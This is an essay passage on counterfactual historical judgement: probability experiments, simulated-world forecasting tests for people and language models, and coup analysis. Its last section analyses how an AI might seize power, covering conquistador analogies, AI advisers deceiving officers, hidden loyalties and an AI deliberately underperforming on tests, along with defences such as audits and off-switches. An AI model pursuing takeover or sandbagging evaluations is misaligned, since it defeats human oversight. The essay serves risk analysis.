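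The size of that drop is uncertain because the groups were small. Even if each correlation came from half of the 64 experts, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. It is also unclear whether more unpacking has more effect. In an account published before the paper, Lebow described three groups of experts. One only judged the crisis, another first read about three junctures where it could have turned out differently, and a third also read arguments for why each alternative was plausible. He wrote that judgements of contingency rose in proportion to the unpacking. The published paper, however, reported no difference between moderate and heavy unpacking. If that is right, a few alternatives may be enough to change people's minds, and further arguments add little.

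In a third experiment, which covered several centuries rather than thirteen days, Tetlock and Lebow asked experts when it became inevitable that a small number of Europeans would dominate much of the world, and when every alternative became impossible. The results followed the same pattern, and unpacking the alternatives brought the sum of the probabilities to 1.41.

The missile crisis lasted less than two weeks, but the experts' answers about it were almost as inconsistent as their answers about the rise of the West (1.38 and 1.41). A short time span makes it easier to trace the effects of one specific change, as Fearon argued, but it does not seem to help people much in adding up all the changes that could have happened. This matters for a common defence of counterfactual history. A blog post, *Tetlock and Counter-factual History*, argues that Tetlock's work shows experts to be overconfident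 rather than ignorant, and that many counterfactuals are fairly safe if they cover only the next decade or two. Its example, which seems reasonable, is that Julius Caesar would very likely have led Rome for another five to ten years if he had escaped assassination in 44 BCE.

Researchers do not seem to have repeated these experiments with a new group of specialists on the crisis. The general pattern is more reliable than the exact sums because it appeared for two very different subjects, but there is no reason to expect experts on a particular coup to reach exactly 1.38.

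### Correction or inflation

Unpacking may correct hindsight bias. The experts all knew that the crisis had ended peacefully, so they may have given too little weight to endings they had not imagined. Lebow holds that people retain a great deal of uncertainty about past turning points, and that counterfactuals help them recover it. The weaker correlation with theory fits this explanation, since it suggests that unpacking made experts rely less on their general theories. Adding the same amount to everyone's estimate would not have changed the correlation.

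Another experiment supports this reading because its answers could be checked against a record. Tetlock describes asking forecasters, once the outcomes were known, to recall their earlier predictions. Those who first considered other ways events could have turned out remembered their predictions more accurately, so considering alternatives does reduce hindsight bias about one's own past opinions. However, the recorded predictions show only what the forecasters had believed, not how probable the events had been.

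The other interpretation is that unpacking inflates the probability of whatever people unpack. The probabilities should have summed to 1, and their sum moved further from 1 after unpacking. This most affected people with a low need for closure, who resemble the experts Tetlock calls "foxes", who draw on many ideas, rather than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea. Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *Predicting the Past* that in Tetlock's forecasting research, foxes showed modest foresight and hedgehogs did no better than random guessing. The open-mindedness that helps experts forecast may therefore also make them believe too many stories about how the past could have gone.

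Unpacking also raises probability estimates in forecasts, where hindsight cannot be the explanation. Tetlock says that the probabilities "get out of control" whether people imagine alternative pasts or possible futures, and that "people see too much likelihood in too many scenarios." If unpacking raises estimates even when nobody yet knows the outcome, a rise in estimates of past events does not show that the original estimates were too low.

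Tetlock has since warned about inflated probabilities, while Lebow and his coauthors claim in their chapter *Facing Nuclear War* (2023) that rigorous counterfactual analysis shows the risks of unintended and runaway escalation were higher than generally assumed. That may well be true of the missile crisis, and documents about what commanders were ready to do could support it. The experiments cannot support it, because experts would probably have raised their estimates after unpacking even if the true risk had been small.

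Tetlock and Lebow recommended that scholars use both framings and balance them, asking why the actual outcome happened as well as how the alternatives could have happened. Lebow acknowledges that this uses one bias to reduce another. However, opposite errors cancel only if they are the same size. If hindsight raises the estimated chance of peace by 10 percentage points and unpacking lowers it by 30, the corrected estimate is 20 points too low, a larger error than the original 10.

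Two probabilities that add up to 1 can still be inaccurate. At the 2015 seminar, Tetlock suggested that coherence is necessary for accuracy but not sufficient. The political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that an incoherent judge could still be pretty good, and he was right in a practical sense. Suppose the true chance of peace was 0.60. An expert who estimates 0.62 for peace and 0.45 for violence is incoherent, but neither estimate is off by more than 0.05. An expert who estimates 0.95 and 0.05 is coherent, but both estimates are off by 0.35. When a sum is above 1, researchers can tell that at least one of the two estimates is too high, but not which one. To find out, they need cases where they know the true probabilities, such as simulated worlds.

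### A procedure for a coup

A historian can use the same method to estimate how close a coup came to failing, and would then know at least how much the answer depends on the question. For the colonel's coup, it could work like this:

1. Fix the date and the outcome. The historian might ask about the situation at the launch, at 3:00 a.m. on 10 June, and count the coup as a success if the colonel took office and held it for seven days.
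2. Record what each judge already believes about coups, before mentioning this one. The historian can then check whether the judges' answers merely repeat their theories.
3. Give all the judges the same file of evidence and the same base rate, and divide them at random into groups that do not talk to one another.
4. Ask one group when success became inevitable, and how probable it was at each earlier hour.
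5. Ask another group when every kind of failure became impossible, and how probable failure was at each earlier hour.
6. Ask a third group for the probability of each specific kind of failure. The kinds must not overlap, so the historian can define them by whatever stops the coup first, such as an arrest at a checkpoint, resistance by the palace guard or an attack by the armoured regiment. The list also needs an entry for everything else.
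7. Add the first group's probability of success to each of the other groups' probabilities of failure, show the judges any contradiction, and ask them to revise their answers and explain what they changed.

Averaging the estimates of several judges is better than relying on one, because their separate mistakes partly cancel. Gill and colleagues also recommend "dialectical bootstrapping", in which a person makes an estimate, considers why it might be wrong and then makes another. But averaging does not remove an error that all the judges share, which could arise if they all know that the colonel won. The historian could disguise an obscure coup by changing the names and leaving out the ending, but this would not work for the missile crisis. Even for the coup, the file might give the outcome away if the person who compiled it kept the facts that seemed important afterwards.

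Suppose that, for some coup, the first group puts the probability of success at the launch at 0.60. The second group, which judges failure as a whole, says 0.59, and the third group's separate failures add up to 0.78. The first two figures sum to 1.19, as in the first missile crisis experiment. Success and the itemised failures sum to

0.60 + 0.78 = 1.38,

which matches the figure after unpacking. A simple way to make these consistent is to divide each by their total. The probability of success becomes

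0.60 ÷ 1.38 ≈ 0.43,

and the probability of failure becomes 0.57. If the judges cannot resolve the contradiction themselves, the historian should report a success probability of between 0.43 and 0.60. Using the second group's figure for failure would give 0.60 ÷ 1.19, or about 0.50, which is inside that range.

Rescaling is a convention that assumes both sides overstated their probabilities in the same proportion, which the answers don't show. If the whole excess came from itemising the failures, the correct probability of success would be 0.60. If it all came from hindsight about the success, the probability would be 1 − 0.78, or 0.22. Subtracting an equal amount from each side would give 0.41. The range from 0.43 to 0.60 leaves out the two lower figures because the experiments give a reason to distrust itemised totals, but a historian who considers hindsight the greater problem could reasonably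 extend it downwards.

The rescaled figure also depends on how the historian wrote the list. If a longer list of failures had raised their total from 0.78 to 0.95, the probability of success would be 0.39. If another group had instead itemised the ways the coup could succeed and reached a total of 0.80, the original 0.78 for failures would give a probability of success of 0.51. A critic can therefore make a coup look lucky by itemising only the ways it could fail, and an admirer can do the opposite. It is fairer to itemise both sides in similar detail, although there is no exact way to tell when two lists are equally detailed.

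Outside evidence can help decide where the excess belongs. About half of launched coups succeed, which is inside the range, so the base rate alone doesn't favour either end. But suppose the plotters also failed to secure the main garrison, and that this lowers the chance of success to 25 percent, as it did with the invented frequencies used earlier. The 22 percent left by the itemised failures would then look more accurate than the first group's 60 percent. The historian should ask that group what evidence outweighed the failure to secure the garrison.

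A historian may also want to know which judges to trust. Specialist knowledge is not enough, since Gill and colleagues cite research in which social scientists predicted social trends during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic no better than ordinary Americans. Gill and colleagues propose scoring historians on "retrodictions", predictions about the contents of undiscovered or unreleased evidence. In a retrodiction tournament, the organisers would collect newly released documents, describe their background to the participants, and ask each participant to predict what the documents contain and state how confident they are. Nobody yet knows whether foxes or hedgehogs would do better.

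Gill and colleagues point out that retrodiction differs from counterfactual reasoning because it concerns what really happened. A judge could be good at one and poor at the other. Tetlock asked whether people who had correctly foreseen the sectarian conflict after the American invasion of Iraq would also be more reliable about what would have happened without an invasion. Axelrod thought that skill should carry over only between questions that call for similar knowledge. The most useful test for the colonel's coup would therefore be about the armoured regiment. If the commander's letters to his brother were still sealed, the historian could ask each judge to guess what the commander had written in them about the president, and then open them. The historian could then give more weight to the judges who had guessed correctly when estimating whether the commander would have obeyed the call.

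## Testing counterfactual judgement in simulated worlds

Opening the commander's letters would show which judges had understood him, but not what he would have done if the president's call had reached him. A Brier score compares a forecast with an outcome, and there is no outcome to use here because the call never went through. If one historian gives the regiment an 80 percent chance of crushing the coup and another gives it 20 percent, no later event can show which estimate was better. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, faced the same problem. Agencies draw lessons from their failures by asking what would have worked instead. *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains that hardly anyone had measured whether the answers were accurate.

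A simulated world gets round the problem because researchers can save it, change one fact and run it again. Suppose a computer plays on from a saved position 1,000 times, with different random numbers each time, and a usurper wins 200 of the games. His chance of success at that date is about 20 percent, with a standard error of a little over one percentage point. If he wins 450 of another 1,000 games in which his rival has lost a bridge, the loss of the bridge raised his chance by about 25 percentage points. Judges who have seen only one game can estimate both figures, and the researchers can score their estimates. *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022) reports on a programme that used simulations in a similar way to test social scientists' research methods.

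### People who forecast what would have happened

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) reports that IARPA's FOCUS programme ran from 2018 to 2021 and cost tens of millions of dollars. Hundreds of people in the programme predicted outcomes in complex simulations, including the strategy game Civilization V, in which players build cities, discover technologies and fight wars. Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes how the first round worked.

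The computer played the game against itself for 500 turns, and the forecasters received a report of what happened. In one game, the Inca ended as by far the strongest power. The forecasters had to judge how the Inca would have done if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. The researchers could find out by rerunning the game many times without the river.

Four teams competed. Students of intelligence analysis at Mercyhurst University were the control group and got no extra training. Tetlock's team consisted of "superforecasters", people who had scored in the top 2 percent in earlier tournaments on world events. Over a year, 30 of them answered 100 questions about four simulations. Raytheon BBN, a research company, recruited volunteers through advertisements in Dayton, Ohio, screened them with intelligence and personality tests, and took them through eight steps that alternated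 work alone with discussion. Charles River Analytics, another research company, entered the fourth team.

The superforecasters came first, 0.6 standard deviations above the students. If those are standard deviations of the students' scores, and the scores followed a bell curve, a typical superforecaster did better than about 73 percent of the students. Raytheon BBN came second at 0.37, or better than about 64 percent on the same assumptions, and Charles River did about as well as the control group. Charles River Analytics' *The “What If” Continuum* presents its method as a way to make analysts consider more than one path events could have taken. One round is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that considering more alternatives is enough to make people accurate. That fits the missile crisis experiments, in which experts who considered more alternatives gave less coherent probabilities.

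The teams differed in both method and talent, so the ranking doesn't show how much each contributed. The winners' approach is still worth copying. Ezra Karger, then a doctoral student in economics, began with a base rate. His team could run 50 practice games with six civilisations each, so he checked how all 300 civilisations had done before he read the report. His teammate Elaine Rich, a retired pharmacist, began by reducing the 57-page report to about 200 words. They turned to the river only after these steps. They also considered that its loss might have helped the Inca, since rivals might have attacked bigger threats first. Under Lebow's criterion about interconnected causes, historians should look for effects of this kind.

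Knowledge of the subject did not guarantee accuracy. In a simulated epidemic called PurplePox, forecasters saw data from one county and had to say what would have happened across a whole island if schools had closed early. The superforecasters were the most accurate team. Epidemiologists who had volunteered to advise them also made predictions, which Barbara Mellers, a psychologist who worked on the project, called "way off".

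These figures come from the first round only, and IARPA's summary of the finished programme gives no scores. However, *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, by Widmer, Summerville and colleagues on Raytheon BBN's side, compares ways to combine forecasts. Teams of three spent 12 hours over six days on 18 questions about one of five simulations. Each person made an initial forecast, discussed it with the team and revised it. The researchers compared various combinations with a plain average of the final forecasts.

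Including each person's earlier forecast as well as the revised one improved the score most, by 0.0066. Weighting people by how closely they had followed the procedure improved it by 0.0052, and weighting them by numeracy and reasoning tests improved it by 0.0023. Giving more weight to the people whom their teammates trusted most made it worse by 0.0034. Giving more weight to people who had been accurate about factual outcomes also made the counterfactual forecasts slightly worse, by 0.0019. These changes are small, and some may be due to chance, but the last one is a reason to test the plan to pick judges by their guesses about the commander's letters before relying on it.

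### AI systems and altered games

Karger later helped to build a similar test for AI systems, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), which uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. A language model reads a report on the first 60 turns and forecasts the state of the game at 30-turn intervals up to turn 270. In one game, a civilisation called the Komi held 19 cities at turn 60, and the model had to estimate the probability that they would hold more than 25 at turn 240.

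The researchers make a counterfactual question by copying the saved game at turn 60, altering the copy and letting it run. They have tried two alterations: switching a civilisation's government to a republic, and adding 500 gold to its treasury. The model forecasts the same quantity with and without being told of the change, and the researchers score both forecasts against the altered game. If the forecast made with knowledge of the change is closer, the model has gained from reasoning about it.

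Lee and colleagues report detailed results for nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which newer systems have since overtaken. On ordinary questions, their average Brier scores ran from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Answering 50 percent to every question would score 0.25, which is better than some of the models did. The models made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself, so they had not misread the report. Their average score worsened from 0.205 on questions about 30 turns ahead to 0.264 on questions about 210 turns ahead.

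Being told about the change improved all nine models' average scores, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. A tenth model, Claude Opus 4.5, did worse. It scored 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added a condition that changed nothing, but its score rose to 0.360 with the switch to a republic. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to the content of the change and not just to the word "if". It may have greatly overestimated the effects of a new form of government, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm that.

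Ten members of the public tried 24 of the questions about quantities. Their pooled forecasts had an error of 0.154, compared with 0.152 for spreading the probability evenly over the five possible answers. The group was too small to generalize much from, but these participants got no measurable benefit from two detailed reports on the games.

The models were especially poor at foreseeing collapse. For each quantity, they had to give a level that they thought it had only a 10 percent chance of falling below. At the two most distant dates, about half of the treasuries fell below that level. A seizure of power is also an abrupt break, so anyone who extends existing trends is likely to underestimate the chance of one.

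ForecastBench-Sim scores each forecast against a single run of the game, so a good forecast can score badly through bad luck, as Dulles's may have done. Lee and colleagues suggest running the game many times from each position and comparing forecasts with how often the event happens, which would remove most of the luck.

Repeated runs could also separate the two main meanings of "nearly failed": that the usurper had a high chance of losing, and that a small change would have made him lose. Researchers could pick games that a usurper won, rerun them from the same position to measure how often he wins, and then look for the smallest change that makes him lose. If usurpers who lose after a tiny change also win less often in the reruns, a close call would be evidence of a lower chance of success, and researchers could measure how strong that evidence is.

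### Whether a turning point changes the forecast

Nobody can rerun the real past, but researchers can measure how much an imagined change to it would alter people's beliefs. Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, did this for the worsening relations between the United States and China. They interviewed 15 experts, read many more, and sorted American opinion into four schools by how aggressive and how capable each thought China was. They estimated the probability each school would give to five possible futures, such as China lashing out militarily within ten years.

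Next they imagined four changes to the past. In one, the United States had pressed Taiwan more consistently to build up its defences, and in another it had never invaded Afghanistan and Iraq. Applying each change to the 20 original forecasts gave them 80 revised forecasts. Hardly any differed much from the originals, and no likely event became unlikely. For the school most worried about China, the estimated chance of China lashing out fell from 39 percent to 32 percent if Taiwan had prepared better. Without the two wars, the estimated chance that China would try to seize Taiwan fell by 3 percentage points.

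Scoblic and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which a change to one alters the others. Invented figures show why such a network can absorb a large change. Suppose the most worried school is 80 percent sure that China is aggressive, and gives it a 45 percent chance of lashing out if it is and 15 percent if it is not. The overall chance is

0.80 × 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.39,

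or 39 percent. To bring it down to 32, the school's confidence that China is aggressive would have to drop from 80 to 57 percent. A considerable change of mind about China's aims therefore moves the forecast by only 7 points.

Some of this stability comes from the design. An imagined change affects the forecasts only through beliefs about China's intentions and capabilities. A better defended Taiwan might deter an invasion without changing either, and the network would not capture that effect. Scoblic and colleagues inferred the probabilities from what experts had said and written, and they accept that they may have misread some of the experts.

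They acknowledge the larger limitation that their method measures what people believe, not what would have happened. Without a gold standard, they "settle for a silver one". The method is still useful for identifying which disagreements matter. With a network, the two imaginary observers of Hitler's rise would have seen that they should be arguing about his later chances, not about January 1933.

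Karger and colleagues propose a different silver standard, called reciprocal scoring. Forecasters with good records work in two separate teams, and each team tries to predict the other's median answer. If one team's median probability that the regiment would have crushed the coup is 60 percent, the other team's score depends on how close its prediction was to 60. Forecasters get their scores within days, even on questions that nobody can ever settle. The method rewards careful thought as long as the other team is also thinking carefully. But both teams know that the colonel won, and if this makes them underrate the regiment by the same amount, they will still score well.

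### Keeping the outcome from a language model

Unlike a historian of 1933, a language model can judge a past event without having learned how it ended, as long as its training data stops before the event and it cannot look up the outcome.

Bench to the Future 2, a test built by the forecasting company FutureSearch, meets both conditions for recent events. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues took 1,417 questions from October 2025 whose answers became known by December. They stored about 10,000 web pages for each question, and models whose training had ended before October could search only those pages. The best single system, based on Claude Opus 4.6, had a Brier score of 0.131, and a more elaborate system that the researchers built reached 0.119. They could not test Opus 4.7 because its training ran to January 2026 and its answers showed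 that it had learned some of the results.

This kind of test estimates, without hindsight, how likely a coup was to succeed at a given date, which is what a historian of the coup wants. It does not answer counterfactual questions, because forecasts can be scored only against what really happened. It also has the same difficulty with single cases as Dulles's forecast. The Opus system forecast each of 200 hard questions eight times, and on 89 questions all eight forecasts fell on the wrong side of 50 percent. Liptay and colleagues could not tell which of these were poor forecasts and which were good forecasts of events with surprising outcomes.

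For older events, researchers would need a model trained only on text from before a given date. A model trained on text up to 31 December 1932 could estimate Hitler's chances without information about the Third Reich. But its training data would include the same confident newspapers everyone else read, and nothing about Papen's coming meeting in Cologne. Its estimate would show what a well-read outsider, rather than Papen, should have thought. Researchers would also have to be careful to exclude later knowledge, since a modern edition of an old text may have an introduction that reveals what happened next. The method would be of little use for Cortés, because Europeans had written almost nothing about the Aztec empire before he reached it.

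Liptay and colleagues list regulation, court cases, elections and the diplomacy of the Gaza war among the subjects of their questions, but no seizure of power. It is unclear whether anyone has asked a model limited to old text about one. Guatemala would be a good first case. Researchers could take a model trained on nothing later than May 1954, give it the CIA's cables up to 22 June, and ask for the probability that Árbenz would fall within a month. This would give them a second estimate to compare with Dulles's 20 percent, based on much of the evidence he had but from a source with no stake in the decision about the aircraft. However, the editors who chose which cables to publish knew how the coup ended, so their selection might hint at the result.

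### From a game to 1933 or 1520

There is some evidence that skill carries over between the real world and simulated ones. Tetlock's team was selected for skill at predicting world events, and it then did well in four simulations that had little in common with those events. Among 30 AI models, those with better scores in Freeciv tended to do better on real forecasting questions, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation was 0.63 for forecasts 30 turns ahead, 0.17 at 150 turns and 0.48 at 210. General ability probably accounts for much of this, since the Freeciv scores correlated about as strongly with a broad index of the models' capabilities.

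Simulations may be better for choosing judges than for training them. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a century of research has found it hard to get training in one subject to improve performance in another, even when the two differ only superficially. The psychologist Don Moore told Quartz that people who overcome overconfidence in one field may remain overconfident in others.

Forecasters in both FOCUS and ForecastBench-Sim also had advantages that historians lack. They received accurate reports on the games, whereas historians rely mainly on Cortés's own account of his escapes. Karger could run 50 practice games before estimating anything, but historians can't rerun the Weimar Republic. The game's code determines how a dry river affects a city, and players can learn that effect, but historians have no such rules for working out how Hindenburg would have answered Schleicher if Papen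 had stayed at home.

The computer players are a further weakness. Lee and colleagues warn that skill against opponents who follow fixed rules may not transfer to adversaries who adapt as people do. Officers in a coup try to guess what other officers expect, and anyone judging events in January 1933 had to work out which demands were real. Hitler and Papen each insisted on leading the government, and only Papen gave way. AI forecasters are weak at this kind of judgement. Liptay and colleagues found that the Opus system's worst errors concerned leaders' incentives and whether they would do what they had announced. While a Nigerian university union was on a two-week warning strike, the system gave a 72 percent chance that the union would declare a new nationwide strike of at least a week, because it took the union president's threats at face value. The more accurate system took account of progress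 in the negotiations and gave 30 percent. The union suspended the warning strike and later signed an agreement with the government.

A good record in simulations should therefore count for more in judging Cortés's chances than Hitler's. Cortés's chances are hard to judge largely because one must combine many dangers without counting any twice, and a game with wars, alliances and epidemics gives practice at that. It would not help a judge decide whether to believe Cortés's account of Otumba. Hitler's appointment depended on what a few men wanted in one month. For that case I would trust a specialist who had read their letters over a Freeciv champion, and ask the champion only to check whether the specialist's probabilities are consistent with each other.

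Researchers could bring the test closer to historical seizures of power by simulating a coup instead of an empire. They could program twenty battalions, a radio station and a telephone line that fails on some nights, then run a colonel's coup attempt thousands of times. But they would first have to decide whether a regiment's commander obeys the president or waits to see who is winning. The simulations would show what happens under each rule, and historians would still need the real commander's letters to judge which rule he would have followed.

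## What near-failure can show about AI takeover

People who cite Cortés in arguments about AI want to know whether an AI system that starts with very little could end up controlling a country or the world. They use him as evidence that a weak start does not rule this out, and are seldom interested in his exact chances. How much his narrow escapes weaken that evidence depends on what the argument claims and why the person making it chose him.

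### The argument from the conquistadors

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo argues against the view that a new AI could take over only if it had godlike intelligence or technology that made it stronger than the rest of the world combined. The reasoning behind that view is that the AI would probably appear in one laboratory with little money.

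His counterexamples are three men who had nothing of the kind. Besides Cortés, he cites Francisco Pizarro, who entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor in an ambush and later ruled through puppets. He also cites Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European soldiers. Albuquerque captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean in less than a decade, although his enemies had more cannon in several battles.

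Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors' better weapons were necessary but not sufficient. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He guesses that the conquistadors were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had done this sort of thing before and their opponents had not. In his account, a conqueror gets people to obey him by convincing them that everyone else will, and each victory brings allies for the next battle. This resembles Singh's view of coups as coordination games. An AI could gain power in the same way, for instance by advising one human faction until the AI ruled through it.

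Kokotajlo concludes only that such conquests are "occasionally possible", and that an AI takeover is therefore less implausible than some people think. He also says his cases prove nothing about AI. Near-failures do not contradict these claims, and in the talk he agrees that the conquistadors were almost wiped out several times.

Because the conquistadors won while fighting one another, Kokotajlo also expects that AIs could "conquer the world just fine even while competing fiercely with each other". Cortés's narrow escapes bear on this claim, because one of the gravest dangers he faced was the rival Spanish force under Narváez.

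### Disease and cherry-picking

Readers including Matthew Barnett objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. If the conquests in the Americas succeeded mainly because of smallpox, they are weak evidence of what a small advantage in weapons or cunning can achieve. They would be a better precedent for an AI that engineered a pandemic.

Kokotajlo first accepted part of the objection and added the caveat "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion. Then he started reading a 1,400-page history of the conquests. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he wrote down what he expected to find, including on disease, so that he could not later convince himself that the facts had supported him all along. After reading three long histories, he withdrew the caveat.

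In Mexico, the order of events only partly supports him. Cortés had won over Tlaxcala and entered the capital before smallpox arrived with Narváez's expedition, so disease does not explain how he got that far. But he then lost the city and retook it only after the epidemic. In Peru, plague and civil war had struck before Pizarro arrived. Afonso had no help from disease, but he was taking ports, not whole empires. The caveat therefore seems worth keeping for Mexico and Peru.

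Troop numbers alone are not enough to judge how much disease helped Cortés. By Kokotajlo's estimate, he landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. Even if an epidemic had killed nine in ten of the city's soldiers, he would still have been outnumbered a hundred to one. But if the dead included most of the officers, the army might have been left with much less than a tenth of its strength. Historians could test this by checking how often small invading forces defeated other states that had lost a large part of their population.

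The other common objection is that Kokotajlo picked cases that fit his argument. He answers that three such conquerors from one corner of Europe within a few decades can hardly be a coincidence. He also guessed, when he knew only about Cortés and Pizarro, that the period would contain a similar story, and he found Afonso after about twenty minutes of searching.

Discovering Afonso is weak evidence for a high success rate. Suppose there were twenty comparable expeditions, each with an independent 10 percent chance of success. The chance of at least two successes would be 61 percent, and the chance of at least three would be 32 percent. Someone who already knew of two and searched well would therefore have a 53 percent chance (0.32 ÷ 0.61) of finding a third. If each expedition had an 80 percent chance of success, they would be almost certain to find one. The discovery therefore favours the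 80 percent rate over the 10 percent rate by less than two to one.

A search for failures would have been more informative. When someone asked about failed conquistadors after the talk, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He added that this had nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. The defeats in Florida and Yucatán also count as failures. Even two comparable failures for every success would mean a success rate of one in three, which is remarkable for such small forces. But nobody can calculate the rate from the successes alone. The successes also aren't fully independent, since Pizarro probably learned from Cortés.

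### Newer precedents and the record of stable democracies

More recent writing on AI uses history differently. Forethought notes that there were over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but its main point is that AI could remove a limit they all faced, since even dictators need soldiers and officials who will obey them. If AI systems did the work of those soldiers and officials and were loyal to one person, a coup would need hardly any human support. The plotters in most of these scenarios are people, such as a head of state or the chief executive of an AI company, though a misaligned AI could exploit the same weaknesses to take power for itself.

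*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the Chilean coup of 1973 as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover. Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36 to 44 percent, yet six months later the military overthrew him and ended 46 years of democracy. The coup shows how quickly an established system can fall, but not that the weak can seize power, because the military was already the strongest force in the country.

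Longer lists of precedents include the Normans in England, the Bolsheviks in Petrograd and the East India Company in Bengal. The Mamluks of Egypt are the closest match to AI in one respect, because they were slave soldiers whom the sultans bought as boys and spent years training to be loyal. In 1250 they murdered the new sultan, and they then ruled for more than 250 years. Their rise is a warning about relying on trained loyalty, but they were also the best soldiers in the country when they rebelled. Adding cases to such a list does not make it better evidence about success rates, because people choose the cases for having succeeded.

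Critics of these precedents also face a selection problem when they argue that coups almost never succeed in stable, wealthy democracies, where the leading AI companies are. If a country drops off the list of stable democracies when it has a coup, the countries still on the list are bound to have a good record. Argentina was one of the richest countries in the world before its long run of coups, and Chile counted as a stable democracy until 1973. Some cases are also hard to classify, such as France's change of regime in 1958 and the South Korean president's attempt to impose martial law in 2024.

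The surviving democracies are also less independent than they look, because they have shared technology, alliances and political ideas. Suppose none of thirty democracies has had a coup over some period. If they were independent cases, a true chance of a coup above about 10 percent for each democracy would be hard to believe, because it would produce no coups less than one time in twenty. If their shared circumstances made them worth only five independent cases, the same test would rule out only chances above about 45 percent. Other reasons make a chance that high very implausible, but the lack of coups alone could not exclude it. AI might also change the circumstances of all thirty at once.

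### What a chosen success is worth

One view might be that 80 percent of attempts to seize power from a weak position succeed, and another that only 10 percent do. If a historian draws one attempt at random from a complete list and finds that it succeeded, that result favours the first view, because it is eight times as likely on that view as on the second.

If somebody looks for a success and presents Cortés, his victory favours neither view, because the search would turn up a success on both views as long as there was at least one to find.

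Cortés's margin of victory can still be informative. Suppose that 20 percent of successes are narrow on the first view, where most usurpers win comfortably, and 70 percent are narrow on the second, where few usurpers win. If the person who chose Cortés knew only that he had won, learning that his victory was narrow favours the second view by 70 to 20, or 3.5 to 1. A judge who first thought the two views equally likely should now give the second a probability of 78 percent, which lowers the judge's expected success rate from 45 to 26 percent.

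A narrow success drawn at random from all attempts would have the opposite effect. Narrow successes make up 16 percent of all attempts on the first view (0.80 × 0.20) but only 7 percent on the second (0.10 × 0.70), which favours the first view by about 2.3 to 1. The critic and the admirer of Cortés could therefore agree that he almost lost and both be reasoning correctly, if they disagreed about how he came to their attention.

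The 3.5 to 1 ratio also assumes that writers do not favor narrow successes, but they may well do so, because a narrow escape makes a better story than an easy win. If narrow successes are three times as likely as comfortable ones to be retold, they make up 43 percent of the retold successes on the first view and 88 percent on the second, and the ratio falls to about 2 to 1. If a writer picks the most dramatic of ten successes, that case will be narrow 89 percent of the time on the first view and almost always on the second, and the ratio is close to 1 to 1.

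| How the case was chosen | What the judge learns | Chance on the first view | Chance on the second view | View it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all attempts | It succeeded | 80% | 10% | First, 8 to 1 |
| At random from all attempts | It succeeded narrowly | 16% | 7% | First, 2.3 to 1 |
| At random from successes | It was narrow | 20% | 70% | Second, 3.5 to 1 |
| Most dramatic of ten successes | It was narrow | 89% | Almost 100% | Second, 1.1 to 1 |

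Selection can also favour comfortable wins, since someone trying to show that takeover is easy has a reason to pick them. If comfortable wins are three times as likely to be chosen as narrow ones, finding a narrow win despite that bias favours the second view by 5.7 to 1. Kokotajlo's cases fit neither pattern neatly. He chose them because small forces had conquered enormous territories, but he could choose only from conquests that were already famous, and Cortés's conquest is famous partly because of his escapes.

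We may learn very little from how close a successful coup came to failing, since Singh's account implies that one broadcast could have reversed most successful coups. Narrow successes might then make up 90 percent of successful coups on the first view and 95 percent on the second, so finding one would barely help us choose between the two views.

### What an AI would change

A historical near-failure is relevant to AI only if whatever nearly stopped the usurper could also stop an AI. Cortés could have died on the causeway in 1521 if Olea had not rescued him. An AI running as many copies in several places would not depend on any one copy surviving, so the rescue is almost no evidence about an AI's chances of taking over.

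AI might reduce a plotter's other risks without eliminating them. A plotter who relies on people has to worry that a lieutenant will lose his nerve or tell his wife about the plot. Forethought describes military robots that would obey one commander, and AI workers that could build weapons with no human employees to report it. It also imagines officers who all rely on the same AI adviser. Whoever controlled the adviser could have it tell every officer at the same moment that the coup had already succeeded. This would serve the same purpose as the radio broadcast Singh describes, but more convincingly.

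An AI that needed human partners could lose them, as Hitler might have lost Papen in January 1933. Persuading a president who already commands the army may be easier than building an army, but the president can change his mind. An AI also depends on chips and electricity that other people may be able to cut off, whereas Cortés's men could march to Tlaxcala for food and shelter.

Defenders could also use methods that were never available against a human usurper. AI developers can make a thousand copies of a system and watch what each does in a simulated chance to seize power, whereas Governor Velázquez could not test Cortés this way before giving him ships. Forethought also recommends independent audits for hidden loyalties, records of how staff use the most capable systems, and several suppliers for military AI. It suggests off-switches that do not depend on the AI's own judgement. These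 defences might fail. Forethought warns that hidden loyalties could be very hard to detect and that an AI might deliberately do badly on tests to hide its abilities.

Both kinds of change can be large. Take the earlier illustration in which a usurper must survive five dangers, with an 80 percent chance each time and a 33 percent chance overall. If an AI avoided two of them entirely, its chance would rise to 0.8³, or 51 percent. If it also had to get past three new defences, with a 70 percent chance at each, its chance would fall to

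0.8³ × 0.7³ ≈ 0.18,

or 18 percent. The historical cases help with the first set of numbers and hardly at all with the second.

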